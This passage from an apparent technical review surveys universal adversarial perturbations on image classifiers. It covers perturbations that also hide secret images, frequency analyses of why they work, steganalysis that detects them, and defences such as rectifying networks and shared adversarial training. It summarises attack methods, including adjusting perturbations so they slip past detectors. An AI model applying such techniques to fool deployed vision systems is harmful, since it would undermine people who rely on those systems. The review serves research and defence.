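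The results for individual classes fit this explanation. With noise, the attack succeeded on only 43.1% of cat pictures on ResNet50 and 45.7% on DenseNet121, while most other classes were above 90%. On MobileNet and VGG19, it succeeded on about 54% of frog pictures on each, and frogs were the exception instead of cats. If the grid pushes most images towards one class, which differs between models, images that already belong to that class will keep their label. With photographs instead of noise, the success rate for cats was 88.6% on ResNet50 and 95.4% on DenseNet121.

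The baseline also isn't matched for size. A white image has larger average coefficients than almost any photograph, so it changes the cover more at the same strength S. This should favour the noise, so photographs could have a larger advantage at an equal norm than they do in the table.

A better control would shuffle the secret image's coefficients within each subband, or flip their signs at random, before embedding them. Under an additive rule, this would remove the objects in the secret but keep the L2 norm of the change and its division among the subbands exactly the same. If the altered secret misled the classifier as often as the intact one, the secret's content would be irrelevant. For a blending rule, the experimenter would also need to blend in a blank image to find out how many errors come from weakening the cover image.

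Steganography can lower a classifier's accuracy even when the sender doesn't intend it to. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Vision Models Against Steganographic Perturbations*, Shukri, Qutub and colleagues (2026) hid data in CIFAR-10 images in three ways: in the least significant bits of a quarter of the pixels, in mid-frequency cosine coefficients, and with a trained hiding network. They kept the peak signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels, meaning a root-mean-square change of less than 2.6 levels out of 255. Accuracy fell from 85% to 78% on ResNet-50, from 88% to 84% on EfficientNet-B4, from 87% to 85% on a vision transformer and from 86% to 84% on CLIP.

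These effects are much smaller than those Din and colleagues or Xiang and colleagues report, so hidden data does not by itself make a classifier fail. The evidence is also weak. The test split 1,000 images between clean and altered ones, so a drop of two points is about ten images. Shukri and colleagues combined the three hiding methods in one figure and did not test random noise of the same size. They also describe the models as used with their standard weights in one place and as retrained on CIFAR-10 in another.

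When an attack uses a single secret image, how the attacker chooses it also matters. An attacker could test many candidates on the target model and keep the one with the highest fooling ratio. The attacker would still need no information about the model to embed the secret, but would need the model's labels on a sample of altered pictures to choose it. Trying 100 secrets on 1,000 photographs would take 100,000 forward passes, about a ninth of the estimated compute for training one ATN on ImageNet, and the attacker could then reuse the chosen secret without further testing.

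A fooling ratio measured with such a secret would still be valid if the test photographs differ from those used to choose it, but a secret picked at random would probably do worse. One would need the fooling ratios of many unselected secrets to find out how much of the success is due to hidden images in general. Choosing the secret on one classifier and testing it on another would show whether the attack works without any contact with the target.

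## One perturbation that misleads a classifier and carries a message

Din and colleagues embed a secret image by a fixed rule and rely on the embedding to cause misclassification. A network can instead learn to encode the secret, and its training loss can include a term that rewards wrong labels. The resulting perturbation misleads the classifier and lets a decoder recover the secret.

### Encoding a secret without seeing the cover

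Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *UDH*, introduced universal deep hiding, which trains two networks together. An encoder turns a secret image s into a perturbation sₚ, and the sender adds this to any cover c:

c′ = c + sₚ

A decoder receives the container c′ and outputs the recovered secret s′. The training loss is

‖sₚ‖ + β‖s − s′‖, with β = 0.75

This is the same loss as Baluja's, since sₚ is the difference between container and cover. But this encoder never receives the cover, so each secret produces one perturbation that has to work on every cover. According to the supplement to *UDH* (2020), the encoder's last layer computes (10/255) · tanh, which keeps the perturbation within ±10/255, a limit borrowed from universal attacks.

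Zhang and colleagues measure errors by the average pixel discrepancy, which is the mean absolute difference per colour value, in levels out of 255. With covers and secrets of 128 by 128 pixels, they compared their method with a cover-dependent one built from similar networks:

| Method | Container against cover | Recovered secret against original |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 2.35 | 3.56 |
| Cover-dependent | 2.68 | 3.50 |

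Ignoring the cover therefore made the results hardly any worse. When the decoder received the perturbation without a cover, the recovery error fell from 3.56 to 1.98, so interference from the cover accounts for nearly half of the original error.

They also kept one trained decoder fixed and trained a new encoder of the other type to work with it. A cover-dependent encoder learned to use the universal decoder, with an error of 3.82. A universal encoder paired with the cover-dependent decoder had an error of 18.28, but only 1.96 when there was no cover. The cover-dependent decoder had apparently never learned to ignore the cover on its own, because its original encoder had adjusted each perturbation to the cover.

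### Adding a misclassification term

Four of the five researchers went on to write the 2021 paper on universal perturbations and steganography. There, Zhang and colleagues add a third term to the loss:

‖sₚ‖ + β‖s − s′‖ + γ · NCE( f(c′), y )

Here f is the target model, y is the correct label and NCE is the negative cross-entropy, which equals the log of the probability that f assigns to y. Minimising NCE makes the model less likely to choose the correct label. The target model stays frozen, as in ATN training, while the encoder and decoder learn.

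The attack is still a significant part of the loss even though they set its weight, γ, to 0.001. If the two distances are mean squared errors on a scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 10/255 at every pixel contributes about 0.0015. A cross-entropy of 5 (a probability of 0.7% for the correct label) contributes 0.005 after it is multiplied by γ.

Zhang and colleagues call the result a universal secret adversarial perturbation. They trained it against five ImageNet classifiers with a bound of 10/255 and compared it with a directly optimised universal perturbation that carries no secret.

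| Target model | Fooling ratio without a secret | Fooling ratio with a secret | Recovery error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 93.8% | 13.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 86.0% | 85.0% | 8.9 |
| VGG-16 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 14.2 |
| VGG-19 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 11.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 11.9 |

Hiding a secret in the perturbation hardly weakened the attack, and on ResNet-152 the fooling ratio was 3.6 points higher than without one. The direct search probably stopped short of the best perturbation within the bound, since the secret itself is unlikely to have helped.

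Adding the attack made the recovery error 2.5 to 4 times as large as the 3.52 that hiding alone gave in this paper. An error of 14.2 is 5.6% of the full range. The earlier experiments gave an error of 13.8 when hiding twelve images in three covers, and in the supplement, errors above 60 count as a failure to reveal anything. The recovered images are therefore recognisable but noticeably less accurate.

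The combined perturbation may also be more visible. With hiding alone, the perturbation changed the cover by an average of 2.4 levels, well under the limit of 10. Zhang and colleagues do not report the average for the combined perturbation, but universal attacks usually come much closer to the limit. If this one does too, that would help explain the poorer recovery, because a pixel already near its limit has less room for a code.

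They also don't report the fooling ratio with γ = 0, so we can't tell how many of the wrong labels the attack term produced. For a rough lower reference, Tsuzuku and Sato (2018) tested random noise with the same bound on four ImageNet classifiers in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, and it changed 8% to 12% of labels.

The encoder is also a generator of universal perturbations, since it accepts any secret image and produces a new perturbation for each one in a single pass. The secret image serves much the same purpose as NAG's random numbers.

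### Why the hidden image becomes fine texture

In universal hiding, the encoded secret can be examined separately from the cover. It has a fine, repeating pattern even where the secret is smooth. Photographs have most of their energy at lower frequencies, so Zhang and colleagues argue that the decoder learns to ignore the container's coarse content and read the fine content.

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues tested this with a task they call scale hiding. They replaced the encoder with a fixed rule that divides every value in the secret by ten, and trained only the decoder, which had to scale the values back up. The decoder recovered the secret reasonably well from this faint copy alone, but failed when the copy was added to a cover, because it could not tell whether a smooth patch of brightness came from the cover or from the secret. The copy was strong enough, since its values ran up to about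 25 levels, compared with a limit of 10 for the learned encoder.

In their 2020 experiments, Zhang and colleagues tested random noise and brightness shifts separately. When they added noise of up to 10 levels to the covers, the universal method's recovery error rose to 10.6. With noise of up to 50 levels, it reached 52.3, while the cover-dependent method's error was only 5.9 because its encoder could adapt to the noisy cover. Shifting the brightness of the whole container by 50 levels raised the cover-dependent method's error to 32.4, while the universal method's stayed at 3.5. A uniform shift is the lowest possible frequency, so the universal decoder does seem to ignore coarse content.

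Zhang and colleagues also trained three encoder–decoder pairs to hide three secrets in the same cover. Each encoder learned a different frequency pattern, and each decoder recovered only its own secret.

A later test is less conclusive. Zhang and colleagues measured the recovery error for flat colours, photographs and random noise:

| | Flat secret | Photograph as secret | Noise as secret |
|---|---|---|---|
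| Flat cover | 0.3 | 1.9 | 48.1 |
| Photograph as cover | 1.8 | 3.5 | 49.5 |
| Noise as cover | 87.5 | 98.3 | 100.5 |

They attribute the pattern to frequency, but noise is also hard to hide because each of its pixels is independent. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph resemble each other, so a network can encode them compactly. A decoder that output mid-grey for every pixel of a noise image would have an error of about 64, so an error of 48 is only a little better than not recovering the secret at all.

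### Whether classifiers respond to the same texture

The decoder learns to ignore coarse content because its training rewards this. An ordinary classifier is not trained this way, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it also responds most strongly to fine content, so a universal perturbation made of fine texture can affect its output more than the photograph does.

Their hybrid images are one piece of evidence. VGG-19 was about a third less accurate on the fine content in a hybrid than on the same content alone, and its accuracy on the coarse content fell almost to zero.

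They also extracted single frequency ranges from images, set each to a chosen strength and added it to a photograph. Increasing the strength or frequency of the added content moved the classifier's output closer to its output for that content alone, and frequency had the larger effect.

The most direct tests change the universal perturbation itself. When Zhang and colleagues penalised roughness during optimisation, the fooling ratio fell sharply and, in the hiding task, secrets became harder to recover. Low-pass filtering the perturbation also weakened the attack.

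A high-pass filter lowered the fooling ratio much less, from 94.4% to 90.1% on VGG-19, and made the perturbation much harder to see. On the other four classifiers, the ratio fell by between 0.3 points (VGG-16) and 8.3 points (ResNet-152).

However, this filter sets only a square of 60 by 60 low-frequency components to zero, which is 7% of the components of a 224 by 224 image. Everything with a wavelength shorter than about 7.5 pixels remains, including much of what other researchers call middle frequencies. The result shows that an attack can succeed without the coarsest components, but it doesn't show that the attack depends on the finest ones.

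### The similarity between the class rankings

Zhang and colleagues noticed that some classes resist a universal perturbation much better than others. When they tried to make VGG-19 label every photograph "red panda", they succeeded on about 40% of images in the most resistant classes and on 100% in the least resistant. The resistant classes had repeating textures, such as peacock feathers, while the vulnerable ones had plain surfaces, such as a white washbasin.

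They then ranked all 1,000 ImageNet classes by attack success, by recovery error in hiding, and by the entropy of the Fourier transform, which measures how widely an image's energy spreads across frequencies. The cosine similarity was 0.74 between the attack and hiding rankings, 0.68 between the entropy and attack rankings, and 0.77 between the entropy and hiding rankings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequency links the two tasks.

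How much these numbers mean depends on a detail that the paper doesn't specify. If they subtracted the average rank before computing the similarity, it equals the usual rank correlation, and 0.74 is high. If they used the ranks from 1 to 1,000 as they stood, even two unrelated rankings would have an expected similarity of

3(n + 1) / (2(2n + 1)) = 0.75 for n = 1,000

because all the ranks are positive. In that case, 0.74 would be no evidence of any relationship. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a high linear correlation, which suggests the first calculation, but the formula matters too much to leave to a guess.

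Even if all three figures are true correlations, frequency explains only part of the link between attack success and recovery error. The three figures give a partial correlation of about 0.46, which estimates how closely the two would still agree if entropy were held constant. Some other property of the classes could therefore affect both tasks. Entropy is also an imperfect measure of high-frequency content, since a perfectly regular fine checkerboard has almost no entropy.

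### Where high frequency begins

On this evidence, Zhang and colleagues claim that universal perturbations effective on most images are "strictly" high-frequency. Deng and Karam (2020), in *Frequency-Tuned Universal Adversarial Attacks*, had tested separate frequency bands. They divide an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and use the discrete cosine transform to describe each block by 64 frequencies. Instead of setting one limit on the perturbation for all pixels, they set a limit for each frequency, based on a model of how large a change people can see.

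The method otherwise follows Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' iterative algorithm. The table lists the number of frequencies in each band and the largest root-mean-square change that the published limits allow.

| Band | Frequencies | Largest allowed change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 6.7 levels |
| Middle | 44 | 13.7 levels |
| High | 10 | 17.9 levels |

Perturbations confined to the middle band did far better than those confined to either the low or the high band. Tight limits could explain the low band's weakness, but the high band had the loosest limits. The result contradicts the idea that the finest detail is the most effective, although the middle band also had more than four times as many frequencies.

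The next table shows the fooling ratios for combinations of bands.

| Target model | Ordinary universal perturbation | Middle band | Middle and high | All bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.8% | 86.4% | 90.1% | 93.5% |
| VGG-19 | 86.6% | 86.0% | 90.3% | 94.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 84.9% | 91.7% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 77.0% | 83.1% | 90.2% | 92.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.4% | 72.8% | 82.3% | 85.8% |
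| Inception-v3 | 55.1% | 60.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Although low frequencies are weak by themselves, adding the low band improved the attack on every classifier, by 11 points on Inception-v3. The comparison with the ordinary perturbation is less fair, because that perturbation's L-infinity bound of 10 also caps its root-mean-square size at 10 levels, while the limits for all bands together allow up to 23.5. Deng and Karam argue that the larger change is no easier to see. They judge the combination of middle and high frequencies nearly imperceptible, and it also transferred slightly better than all bands together from four of five source models.

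The conflict between Deng and Karam's results and those of Zhang and colleagues is partly a matter of terminology. By nominal frequency, 43 of the 44 frequencies in Deng and Karam's middle band would pass through the high-pass filter that Zhang and colleagues used. Both sets of results are consistent with the view that effective universal perturbations need content finer than the broad shapes in a photograph, but neither shows that only the finest detail works.

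Tsuzuku and Sato reached a similar result with a different method. A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so a purely linear layer with wrap-around padding turns a regular wave into waves of the same frequency, changing only their strength. The input change that most affects a stack of such layers is therefore a single wave. Real networks are not linear, so Tsuzuku and Sato tested the prediction by adding one wave at a time to the images.

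Tsuzuku and Sato selected a single frequency for four ImageNet classifiers and added the same wave to every photograph. The wave changed between 34.6% and 49.7% of labels with a bound of 10/255, and between 62.3% and 76.3% with a bound of 20/255. Choosing the frequency required only the classifiers' labels. Middle frequencies were the most effective, and the classifiers were relatively robust to high ones. They also examined the universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had published, which seemed to exploit low and middle frequencies.

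Whether such a perturbation counts as high-frequency depends on what it is compared with. Random noise has equal energy at all frequencies, while a photograph has most of its energy at the lowest. A universal perturbation can fall between the two, so it looks fine-grained next to a photograph but coarse next to noise.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) wrote in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial examples are not strictly high-frequency. Zhang and colleagues reply that this mainly concerns perturbations made for individual images. But Yin and colleagues also tested single waves, adding the same wave to each ImageNet photograph with a randomly chosen sign, which is close to a universal perturbation. An ordinary classifier was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. This supports the claim that the very lowest frequencies are not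 enough, which is weaker than the claim Zhang and colleagues make.

Low-frequency attacks can work on individual images. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, found that restricting perturbations to low frequencies made them faster to generate and better at transferring to defended ImageNet models. Restricting them to other bands generally made them worse. *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks* (2019) trained a network to produce low-frequency perturbations, which also transferred better than high-frequency ones. That network is universal only in the sense that it accepts any image, so its success does not contradict a claim about single fixed perturbations.

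### Transformers and the causes of a frequency preference

All five classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' experiments were convolutional. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared convolutional networks with vision transformers by passing clean and adversarial images through the same low-pass filter and gradually letting more detail through. With only coarse content, convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 classified both kinds of image about equally well. As the filter admitted finer detail, their accuracy on adversarial images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on adversarial images than on clean ones at low frequencies. Low and middle frequencies therefore caused much of the transformers' loss of accuracy, though these were per-input attacks on small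 images.

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021), which shares several researchers with Zhang and colleagues' work, tested universal perturbations on transformers. With a bound of 10/255, the attack succeeded on 93.9% of images for ViT-B/16 and 84.8% for the larger ViT-L/16. The perturbations had visible tiles matching the transformers' patches, and the one for ViT-L/16 looked the smoothest within small areas. Filtering the photographs also showed that transformers rely more on low frequencies than convolutional networks do. These results count against the idea that universal perturbations for transformers must be strictly high-frequency, but Benz and colleagues judged smoothness by eye and did not filter the perturbations to find out which frequencies the attack needed.

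Perturbations made on convolutional networks had almost no effect on the two transformers. The success rates were 11.6% to 13.5%, counting every wrong label as a success, but the transformers already mislabelled 9.3% and 10.7% of the clean images. The perturbations could have transferred poorly because transformers rely on different image frequencies than convolutional networks do, or because they divide images into patches.

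An unrestricted attack favours the frequencies where it is most efficient, but the model may be nearly as vulnerable at others. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) finds that attacks on CLIP drift towards middle and high frequencies because changes there do the most harm for their size. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) restricted projected gradient descent to one frequency band against a vision-language model, with a bound of 8/255. The attack succeeded on 79.0% of 400 samples with low frequencies and 82.3% with high ones. Both papers tested attacks made for individual images, so they don't show that one fixed low-frequency pattern would work equally well.

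The same caution applies to Zhang and colleagues' evidence, because the fine texture of their universal perturbations and the agreement between class rankings are correlations. The filtering and smoothing tests are better evidence of cause because they change the frequency content and measure the effect. They show what these classifiers respond to but don't explain why they respond to it.

Several causes have some support:

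- **Architecture.** On most datasets, Tsuzuku and Sato found no especially sensitive frequencies in fully connected networks, although convolutional networks trained on the same data had them.
- **Training.** Yin and colleagues trained classifiers on noisy or adversarial images. These became much more robust at high frequencies and somewhat less robust at the lowest ones.
- **Data.** Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found large differences between models trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, and conclude that the frequencies of adversarial examples depend on the dataset. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) attributes them to both the dataset and the model's own frequency bias.

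A universal perturbation for an adversarially trained classifier might therefore be much smoother than those that Zhang and colleagues examined.

### Several secrets in one perturbation

In *Universal Perturbation-based Secret Key-Controlled Data Hiding*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023) aim to store several secret images in one perturbation so that each recipient can access only one of the images. They use no encoder; they directly optimise the perturbation δ, an array of numbers, together with a decoder that receives both the container and a key. In the main experiment, the secrets are two university badges, and the keys are a plain red image and a plain green one.

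The loss has three parts:

L_enc + L_dec + λ · L_supp

L_enc is the mean squared difference between cover and container. L_dec is the difference between each secret and the decoder's output for that secret's key. L_supp, the suppress loss, trains the decoder to output a meaningless image when the key is wrong. Without this term, wrong keys could still reveal the secrets. On ImageNet covers, adding L_supp reduced the peak signal-to-noise ratio between the wrong-key output and the true secrets from 17.2 to 7.4 decibels.

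With the correct keys and a bound of 10/255, the average recovery error was 1.8 levels. Recovery accuracy fell from 38.5 decibels with three secrets to 33.0 with five. The type of secret had a larger effect, with two badges recovered at 41.0 decibels and two photographs at 29.2.

Wang and colleagues report better recovery than universal deep hiding, which had an error of 2.5 in their tests. But the tasks differ, because the universal encoder can hide a picture it has never seen, while Wang and colleagues' decoder trains on the same secret images it must later output. The decoder's weights could store much of those images, in which case the perturbation would need to carry little information.

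Their own results suggest that δ may not encode the secrets. On the smaller of their two datasets, every reported measure of container quality was the same whether the secrets were two badges, two photographs or two images of text. These include measures that depend on the pattern's appearance as well as its size. If δ encoded the secrets, different secrets should produce different patterns and at least slightly different scores. The published training procedure also updates δ using L_enc alone, which contains no information about the secrets, even though the stated objective optimises δ for all three terms. A simple check would be to give the decoder an unaltered photograph with a valid key. If the secret still appeared, it must have come from the decoder and the key.

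None of the three terms involves a classifier, and a carrier of data has no need to mislead one, because its decoder can learn to read almost any pattern that stands out from the covers. A classifier that is already trained responds to far fewer patterns. For a small change δ, the effect on the logit Zᵢ of class i is approximately

∇Zᵢ · δ

the inner product of the change with the logit's gradient. A pattern chosen without regard to these gradients will usually be almost perpendicular to them, like random noise, and so will rarely change the label. This fits the small losses of accuracy that Shukri and colleagues measured. A carrier can still mislead a classifier by accident if its texture happens to match a frequency to which the network is sensitive, as Tsuzuku and Sato's single waves did.

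## Detecting and removing generated and hidden perturbations

A change to an image can be hidden in three senses: people don't notice it, statistical tests don't detect it, or nobody can read its content without the matching decoder. Someone sending a secret picture usually wants all three, but an attacker who only wants a wrong label doesn't need the third.

Steganographic networks generally change the cover image only slightly. For the 11 hiding models that Liu and colleagues analysed, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between container and cover ranged from 37 to 51 decibels, which corresponds to root-mean-square changes of about 3.7 down to 0.7 levels out of 255. Universal deep hiding was towards the larger end, with a change of about 2.7 levels.

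Zhang and colleagues expect both of their own methods to be easy to detect. They write that deep steganography trades secrecy for capacity and that universal perturbations have high-frequency content. They did not train a detector to check, but two earlier studies cited by Liu and colleagues support the point about steganography. One found that 50 pairs of covers and containers could be enough to train an effective detector. In the other, detectors worked to some extent on hiding models they had not trained on.

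### Steganalysis of adversarial images

In *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) tested steganalysis on adversarial images made by per-input optimisation. They attacked EfficientNet-b0, an ImageNet classifier, in four ways. They trained their detectors only on images from the fast gradient sign method, and set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of clean photographs.

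The best detector, a steganalysis network called SRNet, detected 93.3% to 94.8% of the images from each attack. It did about as well on projected gradient descent as on the method it had trained on, although projected gradient descent made smaller changes, with an average L2 norm of 84 instead of 286. Only 5.9% of projected gradient descent attempts both misled the classifier and escaped SRNet.

Bonnet and colleagues then acted as the attacker and adjusted the same adversarial images with techniques from steganography. SRNet's detection rate fell to 20.7%, and 69.9% of attempts now got past both networks. The average L2 norm of the perturbations rose from 84 to 232, so the larger changes were harder to detect. They conclude that steganography helps the attacker more than the defender, but they didn't retrain SRNet on the adjusted images, which a defender would presumably do next.

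Even the 5% false alarm rate would be a problem in practice. If one photograph in 1,000 were adversarial, a detector that caught 94% of them would flag about 53 clean photographs for each adversarial one.

Bonnet and colleagues did not test universal perturbations. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2017), in *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, computed them for three classifiers at the usual L-infinity bound of 10. The average L2 norms were about 2,400 to 2,850, roughly 30 times the norm of the changes that SRNet detected so reliably. Detection doesn't depend only on size, as the adjusted images show, but Zhang and colleagues' expectation looks reasonable.

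A defender could also estimate a universal perturbation by averaging many photographs that carry it, then subtract it. Apart from clipping, the result is the average of the clean photographs plus the shared pattern v. The photographs' fine detail is mostly unrelated, so it shrinks roughly as 1/√n in an average of n photographs, while v stays the same size. An L2 norm of 2,400 means a root-mean-square change of about 6 levels. If the fine detail in each photograph is around 10 levels, averaging 100 photographs reduces it to about 1 level, and v should stand out clearly. Averaging would also expose the encoded secret in universal deep hiding if a sender used the same secret with many covers.

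### Reading a secret without its decoder

Liu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could find out what a hidden picture depicts, which detection alone doesn't reveal. They trained HiNet, a publicly available hiding model from 2021, in the usual way, then applied its decoder to containers from ten other models, none of which had been used to train it.

The recovered pictures still showed traces of the cover, but people could often recognise the secret. Liu and colleagues measured this by having an image-recognition network use each recovered picture to search one of two galleries for the original secret. The galleries seem to have held 2,500 pictures from one dataset and 5,000 from another, so a random guess would be right at most 0.04% of the time. The table shows results for the smaller gallery.

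| Model that hid the secret | Correct secret ranked first | Correct secret in the top 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ectformer | 64.6% | 87.1% |
| URSMamba | 35.2% | 68.2% |
| Universal deep hiding | 23.3% | 56.4% |
| StegFlow | 3.4% | 14.0% |
| StegFormer | 0.7% | 5.5% |
| Baluja's model | 0.6% | 8.0% |

Searching with the container itself failed, so the decoder must have extracted the information. Liu and colleagues then trained HiNet on covers with stronger texture and secrets with weaker texture, and doubled the weight of one term in its loss. The first-place rate rose to 96.6% for URSMamba but fell to 4.7% for universal deep hiding, so an outsider who doesn't know which model hid the picture would have to try several decoders.

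Decoders from all the hiding models could decode secrets hidden by other models to some degree, though the average first-place rate ranged from under 1% to about 36%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models embed secrets in similar ways. When they scrambled the spatial arrangement of the hidden changes but kept the strength of each frequency, many of the same channels in HiNet's decoder still responded most strongly.

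The low figure for Baluja's model doesn't show that it's secure, since a decoder trained for the purpose might do much better. Liu and colleagues also didn't test perturbations that both carry a secret and mislead a classifier. The intended decoder already recovers those secrets less accurately, so an outsider might find them harder to read too, but the perturbations may also be stronger.

### Repairing the image before classification

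A defender can try to remove a perturbation without knowing whether it contains a message. Akhtar and colleagues built the first defence designed specifically for universal perturbations. It combines a perturbation rectifying network, which repairs images before they reach the classifier, with a detector, which determines whether the repaired version is used.

The rectifying network is trained much like an ATN, but with the opposite aim. The classifier stays frozen and passes its error back to the rectifying network. The loss is low when the classifier gives the repaired image the label it gave the clean original. The detector takes the difference between the rectifying network's input and output, converts it to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, and uses a simple classifier to label the image clean or perturbed. Without the detector, the defence would repair every image, and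 needless repairs sometimes reduce accuracy on clean photographs by 1% to 2%.

For each target model, Akhtar and colleagues computed 25 perturbations per norm using Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' iterative algorithm. They kept five for testing and used the other 20 for training, mixing those 20 to make more. The table shows results at an L-infinity bound of 10, with perturbations added to about half of the test photographs.

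| Target model | Detector accuracy | Share of clean accuracy kept | Share kept after training on L2-bounded perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 98.5% | 96.4% | 94.3% |
| CaffeNet | 97.8% | 95.2% | 93.2% |
| VGG-F | 98.6% | 92.2% | 93.7% |

The 2018 conference version by Akhtar, Liu and Mian reports a success rate of up to 96.4%. This rate is the classifier's accuracy with the defence, on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed photographs, divided by its accuracy on clean ones. It is not the share of attacks that the defence stopped. An undefended classifier with a fooling ratio of 80% would still score about 60%, because half of the photographs are clean. If the defence did not reduce accuracy on clean photographs, a score of 96.4% would mean that accuracy on perturbed ones was about 92.8% of accuracy on clean ones, which is still a large recovery.

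The defence assumes that the attacker doesn't know about it. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the rectifying network could compute gradients through it and the classifier together. They expect the resulting perturbations to be stronger but easier to detect, though they did not test this.

The defence was also less effective against unfamiliar perturbations that were not designed to defeat it. When Akhtar and colleagues trained the rectifying network on GoogLeNet's perturbations and tested it on CaffeNet's, the share of accuracy kept fell to 73.8%. *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports that the network did very poorly against perturbations from a different algorithm, and that several simple input transformations worked better. A rectifying network trained on one algorithm's perturbations may therefore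 offer little protection against those from a generator.

Compression is one such transformation. Akhtar and colleagues found that compressing images with the discrete cosine transform also lowered the fooling ratio of universal perturbations. But it is hard to choose how much to compress an image without knowing whether it is perturbed, and unnecessary compression can reduce accuracy on clean images. They also cite an earlier study that concluded JPEG compression alone was not enough to defend against image-specific attacks.

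### Training on shared perturbations

Another approach is to change the classifier itself. Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate perturbation for each training image and teaches the classifier to give the correct label anyway. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, point out that this prepares the classifier for a harder attack than a universal one. At any given bound, the classifier's average losses must satisfy

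clean loss ≤ worst universal loss ≤ worst per-image loss

The first inequality holds because a universal attacker can choose a perturbation of zero. The second holds because an attacker who can choose a different perturbation for each image can also use the same one for all of them.

Shared adversarial training divides each training batch into groups of s images and uses projected gradient descent to find one perturbation per group. With s = 1, this is ordinary adversarial training. As s grows, each perturbation has to work on more images and the training loss gets closer to the universal loss, while the amount of computation stays about the same. On CIFAR-10, training took 189 seconds per pass through the data, compared with more than 3,000 seconds for two earlier defences against universal perturbations.

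To measure robustness, Mummadi and colleagues searched for the smallest universal perturbation that made the classifier wrong on 75% of images. The table gives its L-infinity norm in levels out of 255.

| Dataset | Undefended | Shared training, no loss of accuracy | Shared training, some loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.9 | 22.7 | 44.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 8.4 | 15.0 | 25.6 |

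The results in the last column come with a fall in clean accuracy from 93.3% to about 90% on CIFAR-10, and from 77.6% to 72.7% on ImageNet. The perturbation that worked on the defended ImageNet model was clearly visible, so it was not hidden even in the first sense. Ordinary adversarial training also did surprisingly well. On CIFAR-10, the required perturbation was only about 5 levels smaller than with shared training at the same accuracy.

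In these tests, Mummadi and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the defended model by computing the perturbations from its gradients. This makes the results more convincing than those for the rectifying network, but they are still only upper limits on robustness.

Robustness to universal perturbations didn't fully carry over to per-image attacks. Mummadi and colleagues also trained FCN-8, the model that labels every pixel in street scenes, and tried to make it output a chosen label map. With ordinary adversarial training, a universal attack needed a perturbation of 62.5 levels and a per-image attack needed 11. Shared training raised the first figure to 111.7 but lowered the second to 5.9. A universal perturbation can only add patterns, so shared training mostly teaches the classifier to ignore additions. A per-image perturbation can also weaken what is already in the picture, such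 as the edges of a window.

### Making the classifier less sensitive

Co, Rego and Lupu (2021), in *Jacobian regularization for mitigating universal adversarial perturbations*, limit how strongly the classifier's outputs respond to small changes. The Jacobian J(x) is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. For a small perturbation v,

f(x + v) − f(x) ≈ J(x)·v

where f here stands for the classifier's numerical outputs, not its label. If the Jacobian is small in norm at most images, no single small v can move the outputs far on most of them. Co and colleagues derive upper bounds of this kind for universal perturbations. Jacobian regularisation adds a penalty on the size of the Jacobian to the training loss.

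They report that this made models up to four times as robust to universal perturbations while maintaining performance on clean inputs. The defence changes the classifier's weights and doesn't depend on a secret component, so in principle it can work even if the attacker knows about it. But it is unclear from the abstract whether the perturbations were recomputed for each regularised model. If they weren't, the fourfold improvement is much weaker evidence of robustness.

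### Training a generator and a classifier together

Generators can also supply the images for adversarial training. Baluja and Fischer proposed training a set of ATNs against a partly trained classifier, each for a randomly chosen target class, and replacing part of every training batch with their output. They would use only altered images that misled the current classifier and had an image loss below a threshold. Whenever an ATN stopped succeeding, they would replace it with a new one that had another random target. They argued that this was feasible because ATNs train much faster than the classifier, but they never tried it.

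Later researchers trained one generator continuously alongside the classifier. Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, set this up as a game:

min over f, max over G: Σᵢ [ J(xᵢ, yᵢ) + λ · J(xᵢ + ε·G(xᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The classifier f is trained to lower the loss on clean and altered images, while the generator G is trained to raise it on the altered ones. The classifier tended to overpower the generator, so the generator took five gradient steps for each step of the classifier.

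In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018) trained a similar pair of networks and also tried giving the generator the gradient of the classifier's loss along with the image. One version applied the generator twice, with a fresh gradient the second time. Both studies tested their classifiers on CIFAR-10 against projected gradient descent with a bound of about 8 levels, though Wang and Yu used 10 steps and Jiang and colleagues used 20.

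| Study | Images used in training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu | Clean only | 91.6% | 1.3% |
| Wang and Yu | Projected gradient descent | 75.3% | 41.2% |
| Wang and Yu | Generator given the image | 91.1% | 44.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 47.0% |
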